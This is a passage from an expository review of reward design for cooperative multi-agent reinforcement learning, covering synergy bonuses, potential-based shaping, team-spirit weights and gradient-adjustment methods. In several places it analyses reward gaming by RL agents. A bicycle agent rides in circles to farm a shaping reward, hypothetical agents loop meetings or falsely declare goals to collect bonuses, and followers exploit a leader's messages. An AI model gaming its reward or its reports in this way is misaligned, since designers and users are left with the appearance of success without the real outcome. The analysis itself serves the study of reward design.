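Raising the reward for cooperation didn't always produce more matching. When individual goals were worth only a quarter as much as cooperative ones, followers learned to exploit the leader's messages. If a message meant that the leader was going to one landmark for an individual goal, the follower chose a cooperative goal that included that landmark and went to the other one. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to buying pasta sauce after a housemate has promised to buy pasta.

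In such an episode, the leader gets 0.25 and the follower gets 1, for a total of 1.25. If the follower had copied the leader's individual goal, each would have got 0.25. A synergy bonus σ above 0.75 would make copying the better choice for the follower, because 0.25 + σ would then exceed 1. The agents would match more often but achieve less. A designer who judges the bonus by how often the agents match could mistake this for an improvement.

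### Agreement without practice

Agents that share some background knowledge don't start by picking at random. In an experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling, people imagined having to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place. Most chose Grand Central Station. Köster and colleagues note that the participants were all students at Yale, who would normally have arrived there by train.

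Language models share much of their background. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) gave agents the same description of a grid map and had each choose a goal. The agents exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If several then wanted the same goal, each separately named the agent that should get it. Two agents choosing at random between two candidates would agree half the time. Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and the best agreed in 99%.

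All the agents in a group ran the same model, so this doesn't show that different models would agree as often. The agents also had to agree on who should give way so that they ended up on separate goals, and a bonus for pursuing the same goal would have worked against them. But the 1/m calculation assumes that agents start with no knowledge of each other, and the result shows that it is too pessimistic for agents that can predict each other's reasoning.

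### Hidden gifts

Agents that share a goal and have plenty of chances to reach it may still not learn which of their actions made success possible. Malenfant and Richards (2025) study this problem in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a small task in which two agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each agent has its own door and gets a reward of 0.5 for opening it. If both doors open, each agent gets another 1. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must drop it for the other.

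An agent loses no reward by dropping the key after using it, and doing so can raise its total from 0.5 to 1.5. The agents therefore have no conflict of interest. But each sees only the squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. This is why the researchers call the dropped key a "hidden gift". The agent that dropped it gets the larger reward only later, and only if its partner finds and uses the key.

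They tested nine algorithms. Every one ended with fewer joint successes than agents acting at random.

| Algorithm | Approach | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | Combine the agents' values into a team value | Never dropped the key |
| COMA | Estimates each agent's contribution centrally | Rarely dropped the key, no joint success |
| MAPPO, SAF | Share information between agents in training | Opened their own doors, almost never dropped the key |
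| IPPO | Trains each agent separately | Kept dropping the key, with slightly more joint successes |
| Plain policy gradient | Makes actions that preceded reward more likely | Rarely dropped the key, few joint successes |

One likely cause is that agents learn to keep the key because dropping it early in training is usually a mistake. An agent that drops it before opening its own door loses its reward. The researchers also suspect that when agents learn from a shared estimate of value, the unrewarded agent's experience obscures what the other agent should learn.

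Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Only the plain policy-gradient agents benefited from being told their own last action. Combined with their built-in memory, this let them connect an earlier key drop with the later reward. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed with the same information.

The successful agents' results varied widely, and Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to reduce this. They split what an agent is trying to maximise into two parts:

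$$J = J_{\text{own door}} + J_{\text{both doors}}$$

The second part depends on whether the partner will use a dropped key, which changes as the partner learns. The correction adds a term to the training rule that accounts for how this part changes with the partner's policy. Since an agent may not have access to that policy, the researchers also tested a "self-correction", in which each agent uses its own policy instead. They argue that this is reasonable because both agents are learning the same task.

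With longer training, the policy-gradient agents succeeded together fairly often with or without a correction. The correction made their success more stable, and the self-correction made it the most stable. LOLA, an earlier method that accounts for the partner's learning, could also solve the task but was less stable.

To use the self-correction, a designer must be able to separate the collective reward from the individual one. A synergy bonus meets this condition because the designer adds it as a separate term. However, the derivation starts from an episode in which both doors opened. The correction can help agents learn from joint successes, but how they would achieve the first one remains unexplained.

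In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards also removed each reward in turn. Policy-gradient agents that received only the individual reward never learned to succeed together. Those that received only the collective reward succeeded much less often than those that received both, even though the agents' interests didn't conflict in this task. The individual reward probably helps because an agent must learn to open doors before a dropped key is useful to it.

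### Learning when to cooperate

Sometimes there is no shared goal to find. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, trained an agent to work with unfamiliar partners whose goals might overlap with its own completely, partly or not at all. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and is achievable, either alone or with a partner that wants the same thing:

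$$\text{worthwhile} = \text{own goals} \cap (\text{partner's goals} \cup \text{solo goals})$$

An agent can go wrong in three ways:

- It can pursue a goal that gives it no reward.
- It can over-cooperate, by pursuing a goal that needs a partner when no partner wants it.
- It can under-cooperate, by passing up a joint goal that its partner shares.

In one of the two test environments, two agents move around a grid with a goal in each corner and another in the centre. A corner gives an agent a reward of 1 or 0, depending on that agent's preferences, but only if both agents go there. An agent that reaches the centre alone gets 0.2. An agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's preferences. Once it steps on a goal, it can't leave.

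An agent should choose a corner it likes over the centre if the probability that its partner will join it there is above 0.2. An agent that can't tell which corners its partner likes therefore has good reason to gamble on a corner, unless partners rarely come. This may explain the behaviour of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that makes no special provision for partners. When the agents had no goal in common, PPO agents chose the centre less than 30% of the time and otherwise went to a corner their partner didn't want. All the other methods made the same mistake to some degree.

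A synergy bonus could make this worse, because it makes cooperation more attractive without helping the agent recognise when cooperation is possible. If reaching a corner together added 1 to the reward, the corner would be worth 2, and an agent would have reason to try it whenever the chance of being joined was above 0.1.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues' own method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from knowing how to pursue it. Agents that want apples all collect them in much the same way, but whether apples are worth pursuing depends on the partner. GRILL first sorts recordings of other agents into types of goal, without being told what the goals are, and learns to imitate the actions for each type. It then uses reinforcement learning only to decide which type of goal to pursue.

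The other environment tests this with more possible goals. Two agents collect apples, oranges and plums, some of which take both agents to pick, and each agent values only some kinds of fruit. The comparison methods often went after fruit that was worth nothing to them or that they couldn't collect. More than 90% of GRILL's attempts were at worthwhile goals, and it earned clearly more. But when the partner shared its goals, GRILL still under-cooperated, slightly more than the other methods did. In avoiding futile cooperation, it seems to have also missed some useful cooperation.

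How well the agent could identify its partner's goals greatly affected how much it earned. A version of GRILL that also learned to predict its partner's actions earned only 5.5% more than the basic version when the signal of the partner's tastes was fairly clear, but 95% more when the signal was very noisy and 143% more when there was no signal. The agent could see the whole grid and had only one partner to watch here, so inferring the partner's goal from its movements was easier than it would be in a large group.

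## Can a bonus help learning without changing the task?

Designers add bonuses either to change which goal the agents prefer, as a synergy bonus above 2 does in the two-goal game, or to help agents learn a task whose goal stays the same. For example, a bonus of the second kind might reward two robots for reaching opposite ends of a heavy box before they have ever managed to lift it. Bonuses of one form are safe for helping agents learn because they provably leave the task's equilibria unchanged. For the same reason, they can't make an agent give up a goal it would otherwise keep.

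### Rewards that cancel out

Researchers call extra reward that guides learning "reward shaping". In the safe form, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state $s$ a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. (This Φ is unrelated to the one that tracked agents' gains from switching goals.) When the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

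$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Moving to a more promising state earns reward, and moving back costs it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no agent can influence the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts an agent's total by the same amount whatever the agents do, so the policy that was best against a given set of partners is still best.

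*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this for a single agent. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the proof to several agents, showing that the Nash equilibria stay the same however many of the agents receive shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) added the converse, that any shaping reward for moving between states that isn't potential-based can change the equilibria of some game. It won't necessarily change them in every game. For example, a synergy bonus of 1.9 isn't potential-based but leaves the equilibrium of the two-goal game unchanged, though a designer would have to know the value gap to be sure of that.

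The potential must be zero at the end of the episode. Suppose a designer gives a potential of 3 to the state in which both agents have picked the same goal, and the episode stops there. With γ = 1, the agents would keep the 3 as an ordinary synergy bonus. To prevent this, *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) ends every episode with a move to an extra state whose potential is zero. The agents then gain 3 for matching and lose 3 on the last move. If agent 2 is on B, agent 1 again compares 3 for A with 1 for B, and it stays on A.

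A bonus with this guarantee therefore cannot settle a conflict between personal and collective goals. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats a correspondence between two models as exact only if it preserves the value of each combination of strategies, and therefore the set of solutions. By that test, a bonus that changes the equilibria turns the task into a different game.

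*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) preserves equilibria in another way. It trains a network to give frequent rewards that rank whole episodes in the same order as the task's own, much rarer reward. If the order is the same and the environment is deterministic, an agent's best responses to fixed partners don't change. However, preserving the order isn't enough when a partner's behaviour is uncertain. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for joint stag from 4 to 400 keeps the payoffs in the same order, but a hunter would then choose stag even if it thought its partner had only a 1% chance of doing so.

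In Abboud and Gal's pathfinding experiments, the learned rewards sped up training. But when agents explored too little, they fell into repetitive cycles, which the reward network learned to reinforce. More exploration reduced the problem.

### The same equilibria, a different result

Potential-based shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

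| Extra reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| None | Agents matched 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | Agents matched 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Agents took the safe branch |
| Plain bonus that favours mismatching | Agents learned to mismatch |

Even a badly chosen potential couldn't teach the agents to mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. It presumably made them try mismatches so often that agent 1 learned to avoid the risky branch. The plain bonus did create a new equilibrium. It paid 10 for entering the risky branch and another 30 for a mismatch, so mismatching brought 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching brought 10 + 10 = 20. (Agents also got 5 for entering the starting state, which every episode includes.)

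Devlin and Kudenko also prove that, for a common type of learning algorithm, fixed potentials have the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth in each state. A single agent that explores enough will eventually correct wrong estimates, but with several agents, the initial estimates change what each agent tries and therefore what the others learn.

This makes potential-based shaping better suited to the stag hunt than to the two-goal game. Joint stag is already an equilibrium, so the agents only need help finding it. If hunters had to walk to their posts first, a designer could give a high potential to states in which both are close to the stag. Without a bonus, the two-goal game has no equilibrium in which both agents pursue the same goal. If the environment itself gave each agent a reward of 3 for a match, shaping could influence whether they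 settled on A or B.

A useful potential can require a lot of knowledge. In one of Devlin and colleagues' tests, 100 agents spread themselves over five sections of a beach, each of which is most enjoyable with seven visitors. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. The agents learned from a "difference reward", which is the group's result minus what it would have been without that agent. Adding a potential made them converge 23.8 times faster. But this potential assigned every agent a section in advance, following the best arrangement, so the designers had supplied most of the answer.

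The same paper offers an automatic alternative, where the potential is the result the group would get without the agent. In the one-step version of the beach task, this did better than the group reward alone but worse than the handwritten potential.

### Paying agents to meet

A bonus that isn't potential-based can give agents a reason not to finish the task. Suppose two agents each receive a bonus of 1 every time they meet at a goal. Once there, they can either finish the task, which gives each agent a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or step apart and meet again. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, and the agents first meet at step 1.

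If the agents finish the task at step 2, each gets 1 + 5 = 6. If they keep parting and meeting, they meet at every odd-numbered step and each gets 10, with the task unfinished. If they keep meeting until step 19 and finish at step 20, each gets 15. Cutting the bonus to 0.1 removes the reason to skip the task, since ten meetings then earn each agent only 1. But without discounting, the agents still gain by delaying completion until the last step.

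Suppose the potential is 1 when the agents are at the goal together and 0 otherwise. They then gain 1 each time they meet there and lose 1 when they part or when the episode ends with them together. Each agent's total is therefore 5 if they finish the task and 0 if they don't, however often they meet. Giving the bonus only once per episode is simpler and also stops the loop, but it still adds 1 to every plan that includes a meeting, so it could change which plan the agents choose.

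Real agents have learned loops like this one. Devlin and colleagues describe a well-known case from the 1990s in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination rode in circles to keep collecting a shaping reward. Ng and colleagues trace several such failures to rewards that were not potential-based.

### What should trigger the bonus?

The formula for a synergy bonus assumes that each agent's current goal is known, but in practice the code that grants the bonus has to infer that goal from something it can observe.

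The simplest option is to ask the agents to declare their goals, but a false declaration carries no penalty. In the two-goal game with σ = 3, agent 1 could declare B to match its partner and then pursue A. It would get 3 + 3 = 6, compared with 4 if it actually switched to B. The designer would record perfect agreement, although the agents behaved exactly as they would have without a bonus.

Agents that get a bonus for visible actions, such as standing in the same place or moving in the same direction, may do only those actions, as in the meeting example. Similar actions can also be a poor sign of a shared goal. In Nisioti and colleagues' cooperative goals, the two agents had to go to different landmarks, so a bonus for being close together would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

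A joint result, such as a lifted box, is harder to fake, but agents that rarely succeed together will rarely receive the bonus. An agent may also receive it for its partners' work. If the result can be undone, the agents can collect the bonus repeatedly by lifting and dropping the box, unless the designer rewards only the first lift. For most tasks, a joint result is probably the best trigger for the bonus once agents can achieve it, and potential-based shaping can help them get that far.

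### Rewards for joint effects

In 2020, Chitnis and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for joint effects even when they haven't yet completed the task. Each of two agents first takes random actions alone, while a model learns to predict what those actions do. When the agents later act together, the method predicts what the first agent's action would do and then what the second agent's action would do to the result. The bonus is the distance between this prediction and the actual outcome. If one robot arm holds a bottle while the other twists the cap, the models predict that the whole bottle will turn. Only the cap turns, so the agents receive a bonus.

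The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks, including lifting a heavy bar with two robot arms and pushing a block with two ant-like robots. The task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Agents with the bonus needed as little as one-fifth as much experience as agents with the task reward alone. A more common curiosity bonus, which rewards any outcome that a model of both agents fails to predict, made learning worse.

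This bonus isn't potential-based, and it can reward unusual joint effects that aren't useful. For example, if one arm holds an object still while the other pushes it, the agents earn a bonus because the object doesn't move as predicted. Chitnis and colleagues limited this risk by weighting the task reward ten times as heavily as the bonus. When they removed the task reward, the agents still learned to act together, but not in ways that solved the task.

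### Drones that advance together

Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward a team of drones according to its least advanced member. Two simulated drones fly through a maze, each to its own destination. At each step, the team part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{team}} = c_1 \min_i p_i - c_2\,\delta - c_3\,\frac{\Delta T}{T} + b$$

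Here $p_i$ is drone $i$'s progress from 0 to 1, δ is the distance gap between the drones, and ΔT/T is the difference between their arrival times as a fraction of the episode. The last term, $b$, covers events such as both drones arriving or a collision. If one drone's progress is 0.9 and the other's is 0.2, the first term is $0.2c_1$, and the leading drone can't raise it by flying further.

This resembles the weak-link game, where even agents that shared rewards coordinated poorly. But here each drone also earns reward for its own progress, so each has a reason to advance without waiting for the other.

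The formula for the first term rewards progress already made, although Su and Aouf describe it as a bonus for advancing together. Two drones that stopped just short of their destinations would collect almost the full $c_1$ at every step. The reward also includes penalties for hovering and for distance from the destination, which should discourage this if their weights are large enough.

In a training maze, both drones reached their destinations in 16 of 20 test flights, compared with 11 and 10 for two standard learning methods. In an unfamiliar maze, they succeeded in 15 of 20, compared with 6 and 9. These results don't show how much the team reward contributed, because the full system also took over the steering when a drone got stuck and trained the drones to imitate successful flights. The researchers removed several of these other parts in turn, but not the team reward.

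### Rewards written by a language model

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write the bonus as a short program instead of designing it by hand. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. The cooks share a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver and get nothing for earlier steps.

The search works as follows:

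1. The language model writes four reward programs from a description of the task.
2. Automatic checks reject programs that don't run properly, and the system limits how much reward a program can give.
3. For each remaining program, new agents train from scratch on the task reward plus the program's reward.
4. The system ranks the programs only by how much task reward their agents earn.
5. The language model sees the results and writes another four programs. It also sees how evenly each program rewarded the two cooks, how often it rewarded both at once and how closely their actions depended on each other.

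The table shows the average task reward per episode.

| Kitchen | Baseline | Best of first four | Best of second four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came in Forced Coordination, where the cooks must pass ingredients to each other, and in Coordination Ring, where they can block each other in a circular corridor. The paper's baseline for the ring contains an error. It is given as 0.15 deliveries per episode, which would be worth 3 points rather than the reported 13. A figure of 0.65 would fit both the 13 points and the claimed nearly twelvefold increase.

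The search doesn't guarantee that a program leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it ranks programs by how well the agents achieve the true objective. A program that rewarded the cooks for passing an onion back and forth would rank low because they would deliver little soup. This protection works only if the designer can measure the true objective. If a synergy bonus stands in for a user's convenience, the designer would need a separate measure of convenience to rank the programs.

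The reported spread measures variation across test episodes, not repeated training runs, so part of the improvement may come from picking the luckiest of several runs. Each program also had only 21 rounds of training, which favours rewards that work quickly.

### Exploring as a team

A bonus can also help a team find its first joint success. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) studied a simulated task in which three to six rovers, depending on the version, must observe a target at the same time. The team learns whether it succeeded only at the end of an episode.

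A common approach is to reward each agent for observations unlike its own earlier ones. This failed when a single target needed every rover in the team, because the rovers explored independently and didn't gather at the target. The new reward compares how common a rover's current observation is, given what its teammates now observe, with how common its previous observation would be given those same teammate observations. Rovers trained with this reward learned to observe the single target together in tests with teams of three to six. Results were averaged over ten runs.

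The paper defines the reward to be higher when the current observation is the more common of the two. But its algorithm reverses the sign before training, so the rovers earn more when the current observation is the rarer one.

Like potential-based shaping, the reward subtracts a value for the previous observation from a value for the current one. However, the values don't cancel over an episode, because the teammates' observations change between steps. The algorithm also converts every difference into a positive number, so the rovers never lose reward they gained earlier.

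Combining the new reward with individual novelty sped up learning with two targets but helped less with one. The best weight on individual novelty was 0.5 where novelty alone worked moderately well and 0.1 where it failed. Aydeniz and colleagues expect the method to become less accurate in larger teams, because it has to estimate how common each combination of observations is.

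## How should personal and collective reward be weighted?

If a designer cares only about a team's result, it may seem obvious that every agent's reward should depend only on that result. However, Durugkar and colleagues found that a team can learn a shared task better when its members also give some weight to their own preferences. They trained teams of four, in which agent $k$ received

$$r_k = w_k \times \text{shared} + (1-w_k) \times \text{personal}$$

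All four agents received the same shared reward, while each agent's personal reward depended on its own actions. To give an agent a preference, the researchers chose a policy, trained the agent to imitate it, and inferred a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The preferences therefore concerned how to do the task rather than which goal to pursue.

In the predator–prey task, four predators chase one prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges connect. They catch it only by surrounding it on all four sides. The shared reward is 1 if they succeed within 100 steps and −1 if they don't, with no intermediate reward.

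The equilibrium condition that gave a threshold of 2/3 in the two-goal game can be applied to the moment before a catch. Suppose one predator could leave to do something it prefers, but the prey would then escape for good, lowering the shared reward by 2. The predator stays if leaving would gain it less than about 0.35 in personal reward at w = 0.15, or less than 2 at w = 0.5. A higher weight makes the condition easier to meet, so the theory gives no reason to expect a lower weight to help.

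The researchers tried a range of weights for personal and shared reward with 23 combinations of preferences, training each team at least eight times. For many combinations, some mixture of the two rewards worked better than shared reward alone.

The same was true in a musical task. At each step, four agents each play one of 12 notes, and they share a reward for forming a valid chord. Only 48 of the 20,736 combinations are valid. The agents also lose reward for repeating or inverting the previous chord. Each agent's preferred policy favours certain chords.

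### Searching for fixed weights

Durugkar and colleagues searched for good weights with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which weights to try next.

| Task | Training runs | Best weights found on the shared reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | 34 | 0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35 | Catch in 17.68 steps on average, more than twice as good as the strongest baseline |
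| Chords | 29 | 0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49 | More than three times the score with full weight on the shared reward |

The search took 34 runs, far fewer than the 10,000 needed to test ten values for each of the four weights. But each run trains a whole team from scratch, and a designer would probably have to repeat the search if the task or the agents' preferences changed. Larger teams also have more weights to search over, unless all the agents use the same weight.

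The predators' low weights don't mean that a synergy bonus should be small. In the two-goal game, weights from 0.09 to 0.35 correspond to bonuses of about 0.1 to 0.5, which are far too small to change either agent's goal. The inferred personal rewards also have no natural scale, so a weight of 0.15 doesn't mean that the shared reward had 15% of the influence.

### Why did some selfishness help?

One reason is that most of the preferences came from competent policies. Three of the four preferred policies in the predator–prey task could already catch the prey. Until a team makes its first catch, every episode earns a shared reward of −1, so the agents can't learn from it which of their actions were useful. The personal reward gives them feedback at every step and, for these three policies, encourages behavior that works.

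The comparison may also overstate the effect of the weights. Durugkar and colleagues describe the fully selfless agents in their search as having no previous preferences, which suggests that they started without imitation training. If so, some of the improvement could come from a better starting point.

But competent preferences can't be the whole explanation. The fourth preferred policy took random actions. Teams with this preference did worse overall, yet they still did better with an intermediate weight than with full weight on the task. A reward for acting randomly may have kept the agents exploring when they would otherwise have settled on a poor strategy. Many learning algorithms include a small randomness bonus for this reason.

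Chance may also have contributed, since if 20 sets of weights were equally good, full weight on the task would come first only one time in 20. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large improvements in the search. The researchers ruled out the possibility that preferences helped only by narrowing the range of policies to explore, but they say the gap between their theory and results needs further study.

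Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, distinguish between using a reward function to evaluate behaviour and using it to guide behaviour. The best function for one purpose may not be the best for the other. An agent with unlimited time to plan would need only the team's reward, but one that can look only a few steps ahead may do better with a reward for something useful it can achieve within those steps.

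They tested this with pairs of agents that had limited computing time for each decision. Some agents spent all of it planning how to earn the team's reward. Others spent part of it learning a separate reward function to guide their own planning. The second group earned more team reward despite having less time to plan. In a task with two natural roles, learning separate reward functions also helped the agents specialise.

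### Raising the weight during training

Another option is to start with a low collective weight and raise it as the agents improve. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this when they trained OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. The researchers call the collective weight "team spirit". Player $i$ receives

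$$r_i = (1-w)\,\rho_i + w\,\bar{\rho}$$

where $\rho_i$ is what the player earned itself and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average for its team. This is a form of reward sharing.

Sharing rewards can make it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions worked, a problem that Ivanov and colleagues call multi-agent credit assignment. To see how quickly this problem grows in a simple model, suppose the five players' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and an action affects only the reward of the player that takes it. The last column of the table shows how much experience a player needs to measure the effect of an action, compared with a player that receives only its own reward.

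| Team spirit, w | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward | Relative experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.5 hardly slows learning in this model, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples the experience needed. But the model leaves out actions that help a teammate, which are the reason for sharing rewards. At w = 0, a player has no direct incentive to learn these actions.

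Berner and colleagues compared different weights in short training runs. At the start, w = 0 gave the fastest progress. Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was the fastest at reaching the highest skill levels in the comparison. But the comparison only went up to 175, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The researchers expected w = 1 to be best later in training, but they didn't test this.

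In a second full-scale training run, which lasted two months, they kept the weight at 0.3 for the first 13 days and then gradually raised it to 0.8. They had planned to raise it to 1, but the system matched the original OpenAI Five before they did. It eventually won more than 98% of its games against the original. Play at this level therefore didn't require a weight of 1, though that weight might have produced an even stronger team.

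The agents also had a common interest from the start, even at w = 0, because all five players received the rewards for winning and for destroying enemy buildings. Averaging these rewards across the team left each player's amount unchanged, so team spirit affected only how players shared their individual rewards, such as those for collecting gold.

A schedule takes fewer training runs than a search, but the designer has to decide when to change the weight and by how much. Berner and colleagues mostly changed settings when progress levelled off. They changed the learning rate and other settings during the same run, so the run doesn't show how much the team-spirit schedule contributed. They don't claim that their choices were the best.

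### Evolving the reward function

A designer can also let a slower process adjust the reward while the agents learn. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) did this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using five-player versions of the river and apple-harvesting games. Each agent received its own reward from the game plus the output of a small neural network. The network took all five players' recent rewards as input, so it could reward or penalize an agent for the others' success.

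The agents learned their policies in the usual way, by trying to increase the combined reward. The system updated the reward networks through a process modelled on evolution, copying successful networks and making small random changes to them. This process had to be slower because a reward network can't be judged until agents have had time to learn from it.

The results depended on the measure of success. When each agent had its own network, judged by that agent's own earnings, the networks mostly became selfish. In the river game, these agents did no better than agents without a network, whose total reward stayed around zero. This is probably because a network that encourages its agent to clean the river leaves that agent with fewer apples and its teammates with more, which makes the teammates' networks look more successful.

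The successful version gave all five players in a game the same network and scored it by their total reward, so a network that encouraged cleaning got credit for every apple the group ate. This worked about as well as an inequity-averse reward that earlier researchers had designed by hand. It also matched another version in which agents kept their own networks but cooperative agents played only with other cooperative agents.

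The two games produced different reward networks. In the river game, a simple network that rewarded agents for other players' success was enough. The harvesting game's network was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that this network also had to discourage agents from taking too many apples. They conclude that a designer can't always predict the best balance between individual and group reward for a new environment.

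The method takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained a population of 50 agents in 500 games at a time, and each agent needed four million steps before evolution could begin to change its settings. The agents also had perfect information about each other's rewards, which they would rarely have outside a simulation.

### Learning separate preferences for each agent

PCMA, the method mentioned earlier with the example of two self-driving cars, adjusts the balance between objectives much more often. Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that evolved reward networks) have each agent learn from

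$$\text{team signal} + m \times \left(p_{i1} \times \text{objective 1} + p_{i2} \times \text{objective 2} + \dots\right)$$

The signals estimate how much better an action was than expected. A planner learns from the team signal and chooses agent $i$'s preferences $p_{i1}, p_{i2}, \dots$, which add up to 1. The designer sets $m$, the overall weight on the individual objectives.

The theory behind the method concerns a single small learning step. Let $b_{ik}$ be the amount by which agent $i$ helps the team when it makes progress on objective $k$. The individual objectives then improve the team's result by an amount proportional to

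$$\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}\, b_{ik}$$

Suppose there are two agents and two objectives. Agent 1 contributes 2 to the team when it pursues objective 1 and 0 when it pursues objective 2. For agent 2, these values are reversed.

| Preferences | Benefit to the team |
|---|---|
| Both agents split their weight equally | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Each concentrates on the objective where it helps | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Each concentrates on the other objective | 0 + 0 = 0 |

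Different preferences can therefore double the benefit or remove it. Wang and colleagues split the sum into a part that depends on the agents' average preferences and a part that depends on how they differ. In theory, these differences are guaranteed to help only if agents favour the objectives where they help the team more than their teammates do. The last row of the table doesn't meet this condition. The theorem explains how specialisation helps, but it doesn't show that a planner will find the right specialisation.

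In the experiments, the planner often did. In one task, two agents had to cover two landmarks, and each learned to prefer a different one. PCMA succeeded in every test, while the best of three standard methods succeeded in 80%. PCMA had the best or joint-best success rate or main score in all eight tasks the paper reports, but some of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three training runs. In a StarCraft battle with eight soldiers, for example, PCMA won 87% of the time and the best alternative won 80%, but the alternative's win rate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

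In the landmark task, training was stable when the researchers set $m$ to 0.1 or 0.2 (collective weights of about 0.91 and 0.83) but became unstable at 0.5 (about 0.67). All three weights are far above the best ones in the predator–prey search, although the units differ. Learning also slowed when the incentive for the agents' preferences to differ was too strong. The researchers compared the planner with random preferences and with identical ones, and concluded that it helped by coordinating the agents, not just by making them different.

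PCMA requires the designer to list the individual objectives and give each one a reward. This is easy for two landmarks, but it could be difficult for agents whose goals are not known in advance.

### Adjusting the gradients

The methods so far all add rewards or learning signals together, which can hide a conflict between them. If a change to an agent's policy would raise the team's reward by 5 and lower the agent's own by 4, it counts as a gain under equal weighting. Another approach is to keep the two objectives separate and compare their gradients, the directions in which small changes to the policy's parameters increase each objective fastest.

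In 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, proposed a method called AgA, which changes the policy in the direction

$$g = g_{\text{col}} + m\,(g_{\text{own}} + H g_{\text{col}})$$

Here $g_{\text{col}}$ and $g_{\text{own}}$ are the gradients of the collective and individual objectives. The last term uses $H$, which describes how the collective gradient changes near the current parameters. The method chooses the sign of $m$ at each step to steer learning towards stable solutions of the collective objective and away from unstable ones.

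In one test of AgA, two players played a public goods game in which they could earn between 2 and 3 in total. After at most 100 learning steps, pairs in which each player followed only its own gradient earned an average total of 2.32, pairs that followed only the collective gradient earned 2.81, and pairs that used AgA earned 2.90. AgA also divided the earnings slightly more evenly.

AgA also did better than the alternatives in the river and harvesting games, but those comparisons are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues included a preference for equal earnings in its collective objective. The improvement may therefore not come only from the change to the gradients.

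In the public goods game, each AgA step took 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one, but AgA needed fewer steps, so its total running time was only about 14% longer than with the collective gradient alone. AgA also replaces one weight to choose with another, the size of $m$. The researchers tried 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000, and 100 worked best.

### Protecting the agent that earns less

AgA doesn't guarantee that an agent's own reward won't fall. When $m$ is negative, the formula even subtracts the agent's own gradient. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, address this with a method called FCGrad. Each agent compares its own gradient with that of the group's average reward, then follows these rules:

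1. If the angle between the gradients is 90° or less, it uses a weighted average of the two, with weight $w$ on the collective one.
2. If they conflict and the agent expects to earn less than the group average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would harm the group.
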